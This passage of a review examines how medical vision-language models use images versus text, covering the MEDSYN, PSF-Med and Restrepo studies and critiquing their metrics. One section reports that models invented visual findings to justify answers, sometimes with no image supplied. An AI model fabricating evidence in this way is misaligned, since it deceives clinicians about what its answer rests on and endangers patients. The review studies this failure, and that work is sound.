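Here $h$ is the list of activations, $B$ contains the directions of the chosen subspace, $\delta$ picks a direction within it and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The largest shifts within the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of the answers. Shifts along the directions that predicted disagreement had no more effect than random ones. Cho and Park also took questions that got the same answer from the image and the sound. Shifting the answer subspace for only one of the two made 77% to 100% of the pairs disagree, while applying the same shift to both made only 5% to 25% disagree.

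The size of that effect is not very surprising, because the answer subspace consists of the directions that encode the answer, and pushing the activations towards another letter should change the answer almost by definition. The experiment shows where disagreement becomes visible, but why the image and the sound lead to different answers is still unknown. The harmless shifts are more informative because they show that a feature that predicts disagreement need not cause it. The same may be true of the similarity scores in REST.

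### Raw scans and written findings

The largest comparison of this kind in medicine is *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 452 difficult cases from published case reports, 398 in English from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 54 in Chinese. A case has on average about eight images from four kinds of test, such as CT scans, microscope slides and laboratory tables. The model also receives the patient's history as text and must choose the final diagnosis from four options.

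Each test result can reach the model as the raw image or as the finding that the experts in the report wrote about it. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract these findings and summarise them, checked the output against the original reports, and had clinicians validate a random fifth of it. On the English cases, every model they compared did much better with the written findings:

| Model | Written findings | Raw images | Difference in points |
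|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.38% | 64.07% | 11.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.13% | 60.45% | 14.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.58% | 49.87% | 15.71 |
| InternVL3-78B | 63.82% | 44.72% | 19.10 |
| Lingshu (7B) | 54.27% | 36.93% | 17.34 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (7B) | 52.26% | 38.69% | 13.57 |

For o3, this means 255 correct answers with images and 300 with text. The model therefore gave at least 45 patients a different diagnosis depending on the form of the evidence. The true number is probably higher, because Chen and colleagues report only the totals, and some answers may have been right with the image but wrong with the text, or wrong in both but with different diagnoses.

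They conclude that the models' main weakness is in extracting fine detail from complex images. That may well be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two forms are not fully equivalent. The pathologist's sentence interprets the cells that a microscope slide only shows. A junior doctor would also do better with the consultant's report than with the slide alone. Two senior physicians, answering jointly from the images, got 72.11% of the English cases right. GPT-5.2 and o3 beat that score only when they were given other experts' interpretations of the images.

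The written findings may also help in less obvious ways. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 to delete any diagnosis named in the patient's background, but gave no such instruction for the test findings, so some summaries may nearly state the answer. The experts may also have seen the whole scan, while the journal printed only a few slices. And since the cases date back to 2015, some of the reports may have been in a model's training data, and the model may recognise their wording more easily than their pictures.

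In a stricter comparison, the text would describe only what is visible, such as "a rounded 2 cm opacity in the right upper lobe", without interpreting it. Until someone runs that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain of 11 to 19 points comes from the expert's interpretation and how much, if any, from inconsistency between images and text.

### How far one test moves the answer

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each piece of evidence influences the model, using a quantity they call Evidence Sensitivity. They calculate it in four steps:

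1. Give the model all the evidence and record the probability of each answer option.
2. Remove one kind of evidence, such as the microscope slides, and record the probabilities again.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
4. Do the same with that evidence in its other form, and compare the two distances.

The distance in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the set of probabilities with all the evidence, $Q$ the set without the slides, and $A$ the average of the two, it is

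$$S=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{A_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{A_k}$$

With this choice of logarithm, it ranges from 0, when removing the evidence changes nothing, to 1, when the two sets of probabilities do not overlap.

Suppose that without the slides, a model is undecided between two diagnoses:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
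| Without the slides | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | – |
| With the pathologist's text | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |
| With the slides as images | 45% | 35% | 10% | 10% | 0.002 |

The text makes option A the clear choice, while the images barely change the model's probabilities, but option A ranks first both times. Comparing only the final answers would miss this difference. However, the measure does not show whether the evidence moved the model in the right direction, and it requires the probabilities behind the answer, which many commercial systems do not reveal.

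To summarise the gap over many cases, Chen and colleagues square the difference between the two sensitivities, add up the squares, and divide by the sum of the squared text sensitivities:

$$\mathrm{NMSE}=\frac{\sum_i (S_{\text{image},i}-S_{\text{text},i})^2}{\sum_i S_{\text{text},i}^2}$$

A model would score 0 if it responded equally to both forms, and 1 if its answers never changed when it received an image. The three models tested averaged 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93, so by this measure they were almost as inconsistent as a model that ignored every image.

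The models did use some of the images. In many cases, only one of the two forms, image or text, changed the answer. The text had the stronger effect in more than 70% of microscopy cases, while the split was more even for X-rays and laboratory results. Laboratory results still had one of the largest gaps, with scores from 1.08 to 1.15. This is troubling because a picture of a laboratory table needs less interpretation than a slide, so its image and text forms should be closer to equivalent. However, the text was an expert's summary and may have left out some values.

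Chen and colleagues report that models with a smaller gap were more accurate. This finding is based on three small models with accuracies of 34% to 39%, and two of them are medically trained versions of the third. The measure is more useful for finding which kinds of image a model underuses, to guide its further training. A model with low sensitivity to images can also follow the text when a scan contradicts it.

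### Turning a record into a string

The hospital's software decides the form in which structured data reaches the model, often without any clinician knowing. *LLM4CKD* (2026), a study of screening for kidney disease, uses two common styles, a list of fields with their values ("History of hypertension: Yes") and full sentences ("The patient has a history of hypertension.").

Even a simple conversion from a list to sentences can introduce errors. In the study's illustration, the list contains "History of diabetes: No" but the sentences include "The patient has diabetes." This is probably just a mistake in the paper, but a conversion program with the same fault would give the model the wrong medical history.

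The format also affects how easily a model can connect a number with its label. In a list, "creatinine" is next to its value. In a table with 20 rows, it may appear only once, as a column heading hundreds of tokens before the last value, so the model has to work out from the order of the tokens which heading each number belongs to.

Units make the problem concrete. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. European laboratories usually report it in micromoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre, and 88.4 of the former equal one of the latter. "134 µmol/L" and "1.52 mg/dL" are therefore the same result. For a man with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, a standard formula estimates kidney function as

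$$\text{eGFR}=142\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.2}\times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

where $c$ is the creatinine in mg/dL. A man of 60 with a value of 1.52 has an eGFR of about 52, a moderate loss of function. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, gives the example of a model that puts 134 straight into a formula expecting mg/dL. Here the result would be 0.2, which means practically no kidney function at all.

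A clinician would notice a result that absurd. Smaller errors are more dangerous, and can occur in the test itself. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in the calculators that supply the correct answers for a widely used benchmark. One calculator used 0.7 instead of 0.9 for men in this formula. With that error, our patient's eGFR would be 39, which looks plausible but puts him in a worse stage of kidney disease. A tester who compares units should check the reference answers by hand before attributing an error to the model.

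Two versions of a finding may not be equivalent if one leaves out the unit. A haemoglobin of 8 indicates serious anaemia in grams per decilitre, but is normal for a woman in millimoles per litre, which some European laboratories use. When the unit is missing, asking which one applies is a correct response.

Reordering results can also keep or change their meaning. Moving the potassium row above the creatinine row makes no clinical difference. Reordering three creatinine values from different days is harmless if each has a date, but without dates it can make a recovering kidney look like a failing one.

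### Fields, sentences and clinical notes

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested 17 language models on the vital signs of 200 emergency patients. They wrote out the same measurements as labelled fields, as sentences from a fixed template, and in the varied style of real clinical notes. GPT-5 gave the following shares of correct answers:

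| Task | Fields | Fixed sentences | Note style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one value | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Calculating from values | 97.3% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Comparing values over time | 86.7% | 84.8% | 72.2% |
| Counting readings that meet a condition | 78.6% | 79.6% | 62.2% |

Plain sentences did almost no harm, but the note style did, especially when the model had to combine many readings. Some of the loss may come from length, because the notes were about twice as long as the fields. A few notes were also faulty; Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 by hand and found 96 correct. GPT-5 could still find nearly every individual value, so wrong values must be rare, but a count over dozens of readings is more likely to include one.

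In a second experiment, which avoids both problems, Nguyen and colleagues started from the fixed sentences and changed one feature at a time. Missing units and abbreviations such as "HR" for heart rate caused most of the errors in counting, and the two together were worse than either alone. Changing the order of the vital signs or the punctuation between them made almost no difference. A blood pressure of "120/70", unlike a haemoglobin value, is clear to any clinician without its unit, so these errors are real inconsistencies.

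Nguyen and colleagues also observe that medical models tended to lose less accuracy between formats than general ones. This is partly because some medical models had low accuracy to begin with. On comparisons over time, MedGemma-4B scored 1.6% with fields and 1.8% with notes, while its base model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 63.5% with fields and 40.5% with notes.

For medication lists, Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, compared four ways of presenting records in FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health data. The models had to list the drugs that each of 200 simulated patients was currently taking. The score, F1, combines precision $P$ (the share of listed drugs that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of correct drugs that the model listed):

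$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

JSON is a nested, labelled format that computers use to exchange such records. Pator recommends sentences for models with up to eight billion parameters and raw JSON for those with 70 billion or more. The evidence for both recommendations is weaker than it appears from the scores.

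The sentences began with a heading, "Currently active medications", so the conversion program had already done most of the task. The larger Llama model did slightly worse with sentences only because the scoring program couldn't parse three of its 200 answers. The other 197 were perfect, compared with 196 perfect answers with JSON.

Comparing the table with the timeline is fairer, since both list the full history by date and mark each drug as active or not. The large Llama model still scored 0.987 with the table and 0.874 with the timeline. With the timeline, it named none of the right drugs for 25 patients, and only two of those answers were unreadable.

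Missing fields also cause trouble. Where a dose was unknown, three of Pator's formats showed a dash, and the prompt had to explain that this meant missing data, not a drug the patient had stopped. The results therefore can't show how a model would interpret an unexplained dash. Other programs leave the field out, write "unknown" or insert a zero, which is false. None of the studies here isolates the effect of these choices.

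### Predicting what happens to patients

Format seems to matter less for clinical prediction than for finding or counting values, which is easier to score. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) used language models to turn whole records into lists of numbers, which a simpler program then used to predict future diagnoses and test results. In the published version, a carefully designed layout with headings did no better overall than a plain list for the main model. Adding dates made the predictions slightly worse.

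Laboratory predictions improved when the layout gave recent values with units and labelled them low, normal or high. AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, rose by 0.006 to 0.021. The labels add information as well as changing the format, because a model can use the label "high" without having learned the normal range.

Format can also unintentionally change the content a model receives. Models accept a limited number of tokens, and JSON uses many of them for brackets and repeated field names. Within the same limit, a JSON record therefore holds less of the patient's history than a plain list.

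No single format is best for prediction. In *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of clinical prognosis, the large open model Qwen3-235B did best with JSON, and smaller models did better with narrative text. A hospital that changes models should therefore test its formats again. It should also count how many individual predictions change, since all these studies compare average scores.

### Tables as pictures

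There is little direct evidence on how multimodal models handle structured medical data. Nguyen and colleagues, Pator and the prediction studies used text alone. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (May 2026), Klang, Sorin and colleagues tested nine language models on tables from emergency departments and wrote that evidence on tabular health records was limited even for text. MEDSYN's laboratory results come closest to a multimodal test, but the study measured sensitivity for only three small models. None of the studies in this section tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

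Tests outside medicine have given mixed results on which form is better. *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025) found that pictures of tables gave scores about 1% to 13% higher on average than text versions. In *Does Table Source Matter?* (2025), Qwen2-VL-7B answered 39% of questions correctly from pictures of scientific tables and 22% from text. It was the most consistent of the models, but its answers from pictures and text agreed on only 60% of questions.

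Charts seem to be harder for AI models than tables. In *Format Matters* (2025), 11 models checked scientific claims better with a table than with a chart of the same data, and only one did better with the chart. Several did worse with both together than with the table alone. If a hospital adds a graph of a patient's temperature to the numbers, it could therefore make some models less accurate. A graph shows values less exactly than a table, so a test should ask only about things a clinician could read from either.

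A medical test could copy the design of *TABVERSE* (2026), which keeps the content of each table fixed, writes it in three text formats, and makes a picture from each. The medical version could use one patient's scan and laboratory results, keeping the scan unchanged and supplying the results as fields, as sentences and as a picture of the printout. The model would transcribe the results in one session and then answer the clinical question in another. If it transcribes a potassium result of "5.9" correctly but stops recommending urgent treatment for high potassium when the result comes from a picture, a sharper photograph is unlikely to solve the problem.

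## Checking which information the answer depends on

A model that answers "no" whenever someone asks about a pneumothorax will pass any consistency test, because it gives the same answer on every run, for every wording of the question and for every version of the image file. If five films in 100 show a pneumothorax, the model is right 95% of the time but misses all five patients.

Few models behave that crudely, but a correct answer can come from the text in subtler ways. Some findings are so common that "yes" is a good guess. The patient's history or the answer options may point to the diagnosis. The same question may also have appeared in the training data. To find out what an answer depends on, a tester has to change the image and the text separately and see which change alters the answer.

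### Removing the image

The simplest check is the text-only test, which runs the same question with the image removed. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this in two ways, replacing each X-ray with a uniform grey picture in PSF-Med and leaving the image out entirely in *Consistent but Dangerous*. A grey picture is still an image, so "no" is a correct answer when the model is asked whether it shows a pneumothorax. With no image, the question has no correct answer, and a careful model should refuse to answer.

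When testing whether an answer depends on the image, everything else has to stay the same, including the model's settings. For *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, the researchers sent every exam question to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in two separate requests, one with the image and one without. They also had to switch on GPT-5.1's reasoning because, unlike in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, it is off by default.

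In the best-known set of these tests, *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft team (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, each with a short case description and one or more images. Removing the images made little difference on the 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, where GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9%, but it made a larger difference on the 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

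Clinicians then picked out 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. The text of these questions contains little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and guessing among the five options would get 20% right.

| Model | All NEJM questions, with image | Without | 175 questions that need the image, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
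| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

The *JAMA* result reflects the questions more than the models. Three clinicians rated each benchmark on whether its questions could be answered from the text alone, and judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could. A doctor who reads about a fever and a productive cough also thinks of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray. High text-only accuracy on such questions is not a fault in a model, but the questions are useless for testing whether the model can read images.

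Of the 175 selected questions, GPT-5 answered 66 correctly without the image, when guessing would have given about 35. It answered 116 correctly with the image, so at least 50 of its answers depended on what the image showed. Its score of 66.3% with the images still overstates how well it read them, because it would have answered some of those questions correctly without them.

### Where the text-only answers come from

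To find out how the models beat chance, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more options, from 37.7% with the original options to 20.0% with all four wrong ones replaced. With the image, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the image makes an unrelated diagnosis easy to rule out.

The text-only result shows that the clue lay in the combination of options. This has at least two possible explanations. People who write exam questions choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the right one may stand out as the option that has most in common with the others. Alternatively, the models may have seen these questions in training, since many are public. When the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", a model could recognise it only by its options, and could not do so once they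 were replaced. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options. They warn in their abstract that leading systems change their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, but with the image present, shuffling raised GPT-5's correct answers from 116 to 124. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also gained a few, GPT-4o gained one, and o4-mini lost six. Without the image, GPT-5 lost ten. Net changes of this size on 175 questions could easily be chance. As with reworded questions, accuracy alone can't show how many individual answers changed, so the test neither supports nor refutes the warning.

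### Guessing, refusing and inventing

GPT-4o may have behaved best, despite what looks like the worst result in the table (3.4%), because it often refused to answer when the image was missing. The other models mostly guessed, which is dangerous in a clinic, even if it is sensible in an exam.

The prompt encouraged guessing, because it told the models to reply only with the number and content of an option. Gu and colleagues gave the models a way to abstain by changing one wrong option to "Unknown", which was the only justified answer without an image. GPT-5's text-only accuracy nevertheless rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, and Gemini's from 37.1% to 45.7%. Accuracy should have fallen if the models had often chosen "Unknown". If they never chose it and guessed among the other four options, accuracy would be expected to rise by about five points. Only o3 scored lower, with six fewer correct answers.

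The way Gu and colleagues combine their tests into a single robustness score makes this problem worse. One component subtracts the accuracy that a model loses when the images disappear:

$$r_1=1-\frac{n_J\max(0,\Delta_J)+n_N\max(0,\Delta_N)}{100\,(n_J+n_N)}$$

Here $n_J$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of *JAMA* and NEJM questions, and $\Delta_J$ and $\Delta_N$ are the falls in accuracy in percentage points. GPT-5 scores about 0.93 and GPT-4o about 0.88. A model that ignored every image would lose no accuracy and score a perfect 1. Another component penalises high text-only accuracy on the 175 selected questions, so the average both rewards and penalises the same behaviour. The separate results are more informative than the combined score.

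A model's explanation is also poor evidence that it used the image. Gu and colleagues read through models' reasoning and found correct answers based on visual findings the model had invented, sometimes without receiving an image. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini on about 100 questions. *MIRAGE* (Asadi and colleagues, 2026) documents the same behavior and calls it mirage reasoning. According to Restrepo and colleagues, the study found that leading models can score at the top of medical image benchmarks with no image, while describing in plausible detail what the image supposedly shows. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that it also found that a model without access to images could rank first on a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions.

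### Text-only tests of newer models

Current models may have less of this weakness than the older ones tested. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations since. Gu and colleagues found that performance under stress improved from one generation to the next, though only modestly.

Later results suggest that the problem may remain. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and MedGemma-27B on three-dimensional cancer scans, then replaced the scans with a blank input. Without the scans, MedGemma's score fell by 29 points on one set of questions about liver CT, and GPT-5.2's fell by 12 to 16 points on liver MRI. On lung CT, the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude did not fall.

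Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest scores, and they changed little without the scans. The study reports that the difference stayed within five points for every group of scans, although some of its figures for individual question sets are larger. On lung questions modelled on radiology's standard scoring systems, Claude got 73% right without the scan and 56% with it.

The wording of the questions may give away so much that the model does not need the scan, or the model may be unable to read a three-dimensional scan, so that the images only confuse it. Either way, the best model's score on this benchmark is not evidence that it can read a cancer scan. The researchers took care to limit the chance that models had seen the questions before, and they note that a strong signal in the text could also come from other clues.

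### Swapping the image

Removing the image makes the input unusual, so a model may respond unusually, for example by refusing to answer. Replacing the image with another patient's avoids this because the input looks normal.

Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions whose answer depends on specific visual features, and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%.

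Gu and colleagues interpret these falls as a sign that the models had memorised links between particular images and answers. That may be part of it, but GPT-5's scores show that it often responded to the new image. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times, and since the right answer changed, it could be right at most once per question. Such a model's two scores could add up to no more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have been right both times on at least 35% of the questions. The minimum is 28% for Gemini and 9% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's scores, 36.7% and 41.7%, add up to less than 100%, so they don't show whether it responded to the new image.

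The new images may also have been harder to read than the originals, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. It would help to know which wrong answers the models gave. Keeping the old answer suggests that the model did not use the new image, whereas choosing a third option suggests that it used the image but misinterpreted it.

PSF-Med contains a much larger swap test, in which the replacement comes from a randomly chosen patient. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran it on 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, together with the grey-image test:

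| Model | Flip rate when reworded | Answer changed by a grey image | Answer changed by another patient's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 33.6% | 30.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 15.0% | 19.6% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 28.8% | 26.4% |

They conclude that consistency and use of the image are in tension, because MedGemma-27B changed its answer least often in all three tests. Three models are too few to establish that, and CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern, since it was the most sensitive to rewording but depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B did. In the newer version of the benchmark, the larger MedGemma is no longer more consistent than the smaller one.

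The percentages in the last two columns are harder to interpret than they appear, because even a perfect model would often keep its answer. If a finding is present in a share $p$ of the films, two randomly chosen films call for different answers with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

A random swap should change half the answers if the finding is in half of all films, but if it is in 11% of films, the swap should change only 19.6% of answers, exactly MedGemma-27B's figure. The grey-image test has the same weakness, because a perfect model that answers "no" to a grey image will keep its answer for every film without the finding.

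These are the results one would expect from a perfect model whose default is "no" and from a model that ignores the image:

| Test | Perfect model, finding in 50% of films | Perfect model, finding in 10% of films | Model that ignores the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer without the image | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Answer changed by a random patient's image | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Answer changed by an image with the opposite finding | 100% | 100% | 0% |

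The last row separates the two models completely, whatever the share of positive films. A tester should therefore choose replacement images for which the opposite answer is correct, as Gu and colleagues did. This takes more work than picking another patient's image at random, because someone has to know what each image shows.

Another patient's film also differs from the original in many irrelevant ways, such as the patient's build and the position of the tubes. Erasing only the lesion avoids this if the editing leaves no visible traces. The study of erased lesions is also the most current evidence on the subject, and in it models as recent as GPT-6 Astra still reported a lesion about half the time.

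### Contradicting the image with text

In practice, an image usually reaches a model with a referral, a history or an earlier report, and sometimes that text is wrong or belongs to another patient. To test how such errors affect a model's answers, Restrepo and colleagues used 1,000 chest X-rays from the Boston collection, half of them normal and half with exactly one of five abnormalities. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the X-ray was abnormal.

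They paired each film with the text of a patient from the opposite group, so that a normal film might come with a description of a pleural effusion. The correct answer was still the one that fitted the film. GPT-5's accuracy collapsed from 83% to 18%. They also tested each model with only the text and with only the image:

| Model | Both | Text only | Image only | Image with opposite text | Expected if the model used only the text |
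|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 78% | 50% | 20% | 22% |

The last column follows from the text-only scores. If a model judges 83% of texts correctly and ignores the film, a text from the opposite group will lead it to the wrong answer 83% of the time and the right one 17% of the time. The measured results are very close to this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could read the films to some extent, as their image-only scores show, but they answered almost exactly as if the films weren't there. MedGemma-4B was a partial exception, because its text-only score was 81% and it would have scored 19% with the opposite text if it had ignored the film, but it scored 28%.

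Restrepo and colleagues also report a negative flip rate of 62% for GPT-5, but by their formula it should be at least 78%. If 83 answers in 100 were correct at first and only 18 afterwards, at least 65 of the 83 must have become wrong. The accuracies are therefore safer to use than the flip rate.

### Whether following the text was reasonable

How bad this result is depends on what the text contained. If the text gave the reason for the examination, such as "shortness of breath, possible effusion", then following it would defeat the purpose of taking an X-ray. If it contained a radiologist's written findings, following it would be reasonable, since a specialist's reading is usually better than the model's own.

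Different passages in the main text of the paper describe it as a report of radiological findings and their interpretation, and as the clinical indication or history. The scores do not show which description is right either. The correct answers in this collection come from a program that extracts diagnoses from the radiologists' reports, so a model that received the complete report should have recovered nearly all of them. An accuracy of 83% is low for that, but surprisingly high for a model that received a note written before the film was taken.

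Whatever the text was, a model that weighed its evidence sensibly would usually have followed it. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from text and 67% of the time from the image. Suppose the two kinds of error are independent. When text and image point in opposite directions, the chance that the text is right is then

$$\frac{0.83\times0.33}{0.83\times0.33+0.17\times0.67}\approx 71\%$$

GPT-5 had no information showing that the researchers had switched the texts. Adding the image did not raise its accuracy above 83% because a model that gets only a yes or a no from each source can do no better than follow the more reliable source every time. A model that also took account of how clear the finding was on the film could do somewhat better, because it would follow the film when the effusion was obvious and the note was vague.

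Restrepo and colleagues found evidence against this defence when they repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to prioritise the image over the text. The answers did not change meaningfully, so a user who knows that the text is unreliable can't simply instruct the model to disregard it.

The yes-or-no format ruled out the best response, which is to point out the conflict. A radiologist given a clear film and a report of a large effusion would suspect that somebody had mixed up two patients, and would call to check. A more realistic test would allow the answer "the image and the text disagree". It would also run each case once with only the reason for the examination and once with the written findings, because a hospital should expect different behaviour in each.

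### Adding irrelevant history

Hospital software increasingly retrieves old documents and adds them to the prompt automatically, so a question about today's chest X-ray may arrive with last year's knee X-ray. To imitate this, Restrepo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five reports for each patient, dated 3 to 12 months before the current chest X-ray. They covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray, and a previous chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. If the current X-ray was abnormal, the old reports were normal, and vice versa. The current X-ray and its text stayed in the prompt.

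| Model | Accuracy without old reports | With five old reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% |
| MedGemma-4B | 84% | 80% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 85% | 71% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% |

The old reports barely affected the two large commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. At most 2.8% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong, and at most 1.2% of Gemini's. Some of GPT-5's changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because it ran at its default temperature. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative, but their figures contradict this for these two models, which evidently distinguished the current text from the old.

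MedGemma-1.5, by contrast, lost 14 points, and up to 18.8% of its correct answers became wrong, although its predecessor, MedGemma-4B, was much steadier. A hospital upgrading from MedGemma-4B would need to repeat this test.

The commercial models' good results are also limited evidence that they used the film. The current text was still present and correct, so a model could do well while ignoring both the old reports and the film. In the earlier experiment, GPT-5 did almost as well from text alone.

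### Agreement between prompts

The same study shows how agreement between prompts can mislead. Restrepo and colleagues put the task to each model in four styles: a plain question, a role-play instruction, a formal request for a consultation and a checklist. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers:

| Model | Kappa in the test with conflicting inputs | Kappa in the test with old reports |
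|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.05 | 0.24 |

If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, a kappa of 0.75 means that two prompts give the same answer for about 88% of patients, and a kappa of 0.95 means about 97%. The two columns come from different templates, so the rise for GPT-5 and Gemini does not show that old reports make a model more consistent. The role-play prompt also seems to be the one with the instruction to prioritize the image. If so, the four prompts in the first column were not fully equivalent.

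Qwen2-VL had the highest agreement in the test with conflicting inputs, but when it had only the image, it scored 50% at telling normal films from abnormal ones, no better than chance.

### Sorting answers by consistency and image reliance

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan propose a way to catch such models by checking two properties of every answer. An answer is consistent if it is the same for the original question and all its rewordings. It is image-reliant if it changes when the image is removed. This gives four classes:

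| | Changes without the image | Same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in every wording** | Ideal | Dangerous |
| **Changes with the wording** | Fragile | Worst |

They applied the scheme to five models on two sets of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The models were MedGemma-4B, two versions of it fine-tuned for consistency, LLaVA-Rad, and a similarly fine-tuned version of LLaVA-Rad. On the Spanish X-rays, LLaVA-Rad changed its answer after rewording on only 1.5% of questions, but 98.5% of its answers were "Dangerous". Across the ten combinations of model and question set, lower flip rates went with larger shares of "Dangerous" answers (correlation −0.89). Sadanandan and Behzadan call this a paradox in which making a model more consistent makes it less safe.

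Part of the paradox comes from the definitions. Suppose a perfect model answers "no" when it has no image. On 100 films, half of them with the finding, its 50 correct "yes" answers change when the image is removed, so they are labelled "Ideal". Its 50 correct "no" answers stay the same, so they are labelled "Dangerous". Sadanandan and Behzadan advise flagging any model with more than 50% "Dangerous" answers, which puts this perfect model right at the limit.

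In one of their own examples, a fine-tuned MedGemma was asked whether a film showed any acute abnormality, and the correct answer was "no". The model gave "yes" a probability of 18% without the film and 7% with it. The film moved the model in the right direction, but because the answer was "no" both times, the case counts as "Dangerous" under the scheme. LLaVA-Rad almost never changed an answer when it received the Spanish films, but its probabilities nearly always changed. A graded measure, such as the one MEDSYN uses for the influence of a single test, would capture those changes.

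The correlation has another built-in cause. Only consistent answers can be "Dangerous", so if $F$ is the flip rate and $D$ the share of "Dangerous" answers,

$$D\le 1-F$$

MedGemma-4B changed 81.7% of its answers on the Spanish set, so at most 18.3% could have been "Dangerous", however little it used the images. As a model becomes more consistent, more of its answers can be "Dangerous" or "Ideal".

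Dividing by the number of consistent answers removes this effect. The published counts then give a correlation with the flip rate of about −0.57, which is weak evidence from ten points that share models and questions. For the Boston films, where about half the correct answers are "yes", the results are:

| Model | Flip rate | "Dangerous" share of all answers | "Dangerous" share of consistent answers | All answers unchanged without the image |
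|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 43% | 26% | 45% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned in 5 layers | 20% | 58% | 73% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned in all 34 layers | 4% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 31% | 65% | 94% | 79% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | 22% | 56% | 72% | 68% |

The warning about MedGemma still holds after this correction. Among consistent answers, the share that stayed the same without the image rose with fine-tuning from 45%, close to the 50% expected from a perfect model, to 73% and then 82%. The last column, which does not depend on consistency, also rises, from 55% to 81%. With only 98 questions, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the original model and the most heavily fine-tuned one is too large to be chance. Fine-tuning made this model's answers more consistent and less dependent on the film.

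LLaVA-Rad, by contrast, became more consistent after fine-tuning, and a smaller share of its answers stayed the same without the image. So training for consistency risks making a model rely less on the image, but it does not always do so.

### When the questions give away the answers

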